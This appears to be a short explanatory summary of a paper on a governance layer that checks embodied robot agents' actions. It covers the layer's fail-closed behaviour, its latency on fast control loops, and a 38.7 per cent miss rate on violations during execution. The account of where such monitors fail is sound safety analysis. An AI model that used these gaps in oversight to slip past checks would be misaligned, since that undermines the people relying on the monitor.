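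*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer, a program that checks a robot's actions before and during execution. If the layer crashes, it fails closed by default. Qin and colleagues concede that this may cause failures in time-critical operations. They also concede that the layer needs redundancy and its own watchdog, but leave both to future work. They add that a robot often cannot pause a physical task safely unless the system preserves its state.

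Such a layer can be too slow for fast control loops. The checks before each action took less than a microsecond in 99 per cent of cases, but passing a message to the layer on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds. The pendulum's network sometimes finished with only about 24 microseconds to spare, so even a 100-microsecond delay would have made it late. Qin and colleagues recommend building safety into the controller or the hardware when the control loop is faster than a millisecond.

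The layer also missed 38.7 per cent of violations that occurred while an action was under way. This figure is weak evidence of how the layer would perform on real robots, because Qin and colleagues tested it in simulation and chose the detector's sensitivity themselves. Their setting averaged 60 per cent across the four simulated environments. Raising it to the maximum increased detection from 61.3 to 96.4 per cent but also produced more false alarms. On a real machine, each false alarm triggers a pause or a recovery manoeuvre, so the designer has to make sure that these responses are safe in every state where an alarm could occur.
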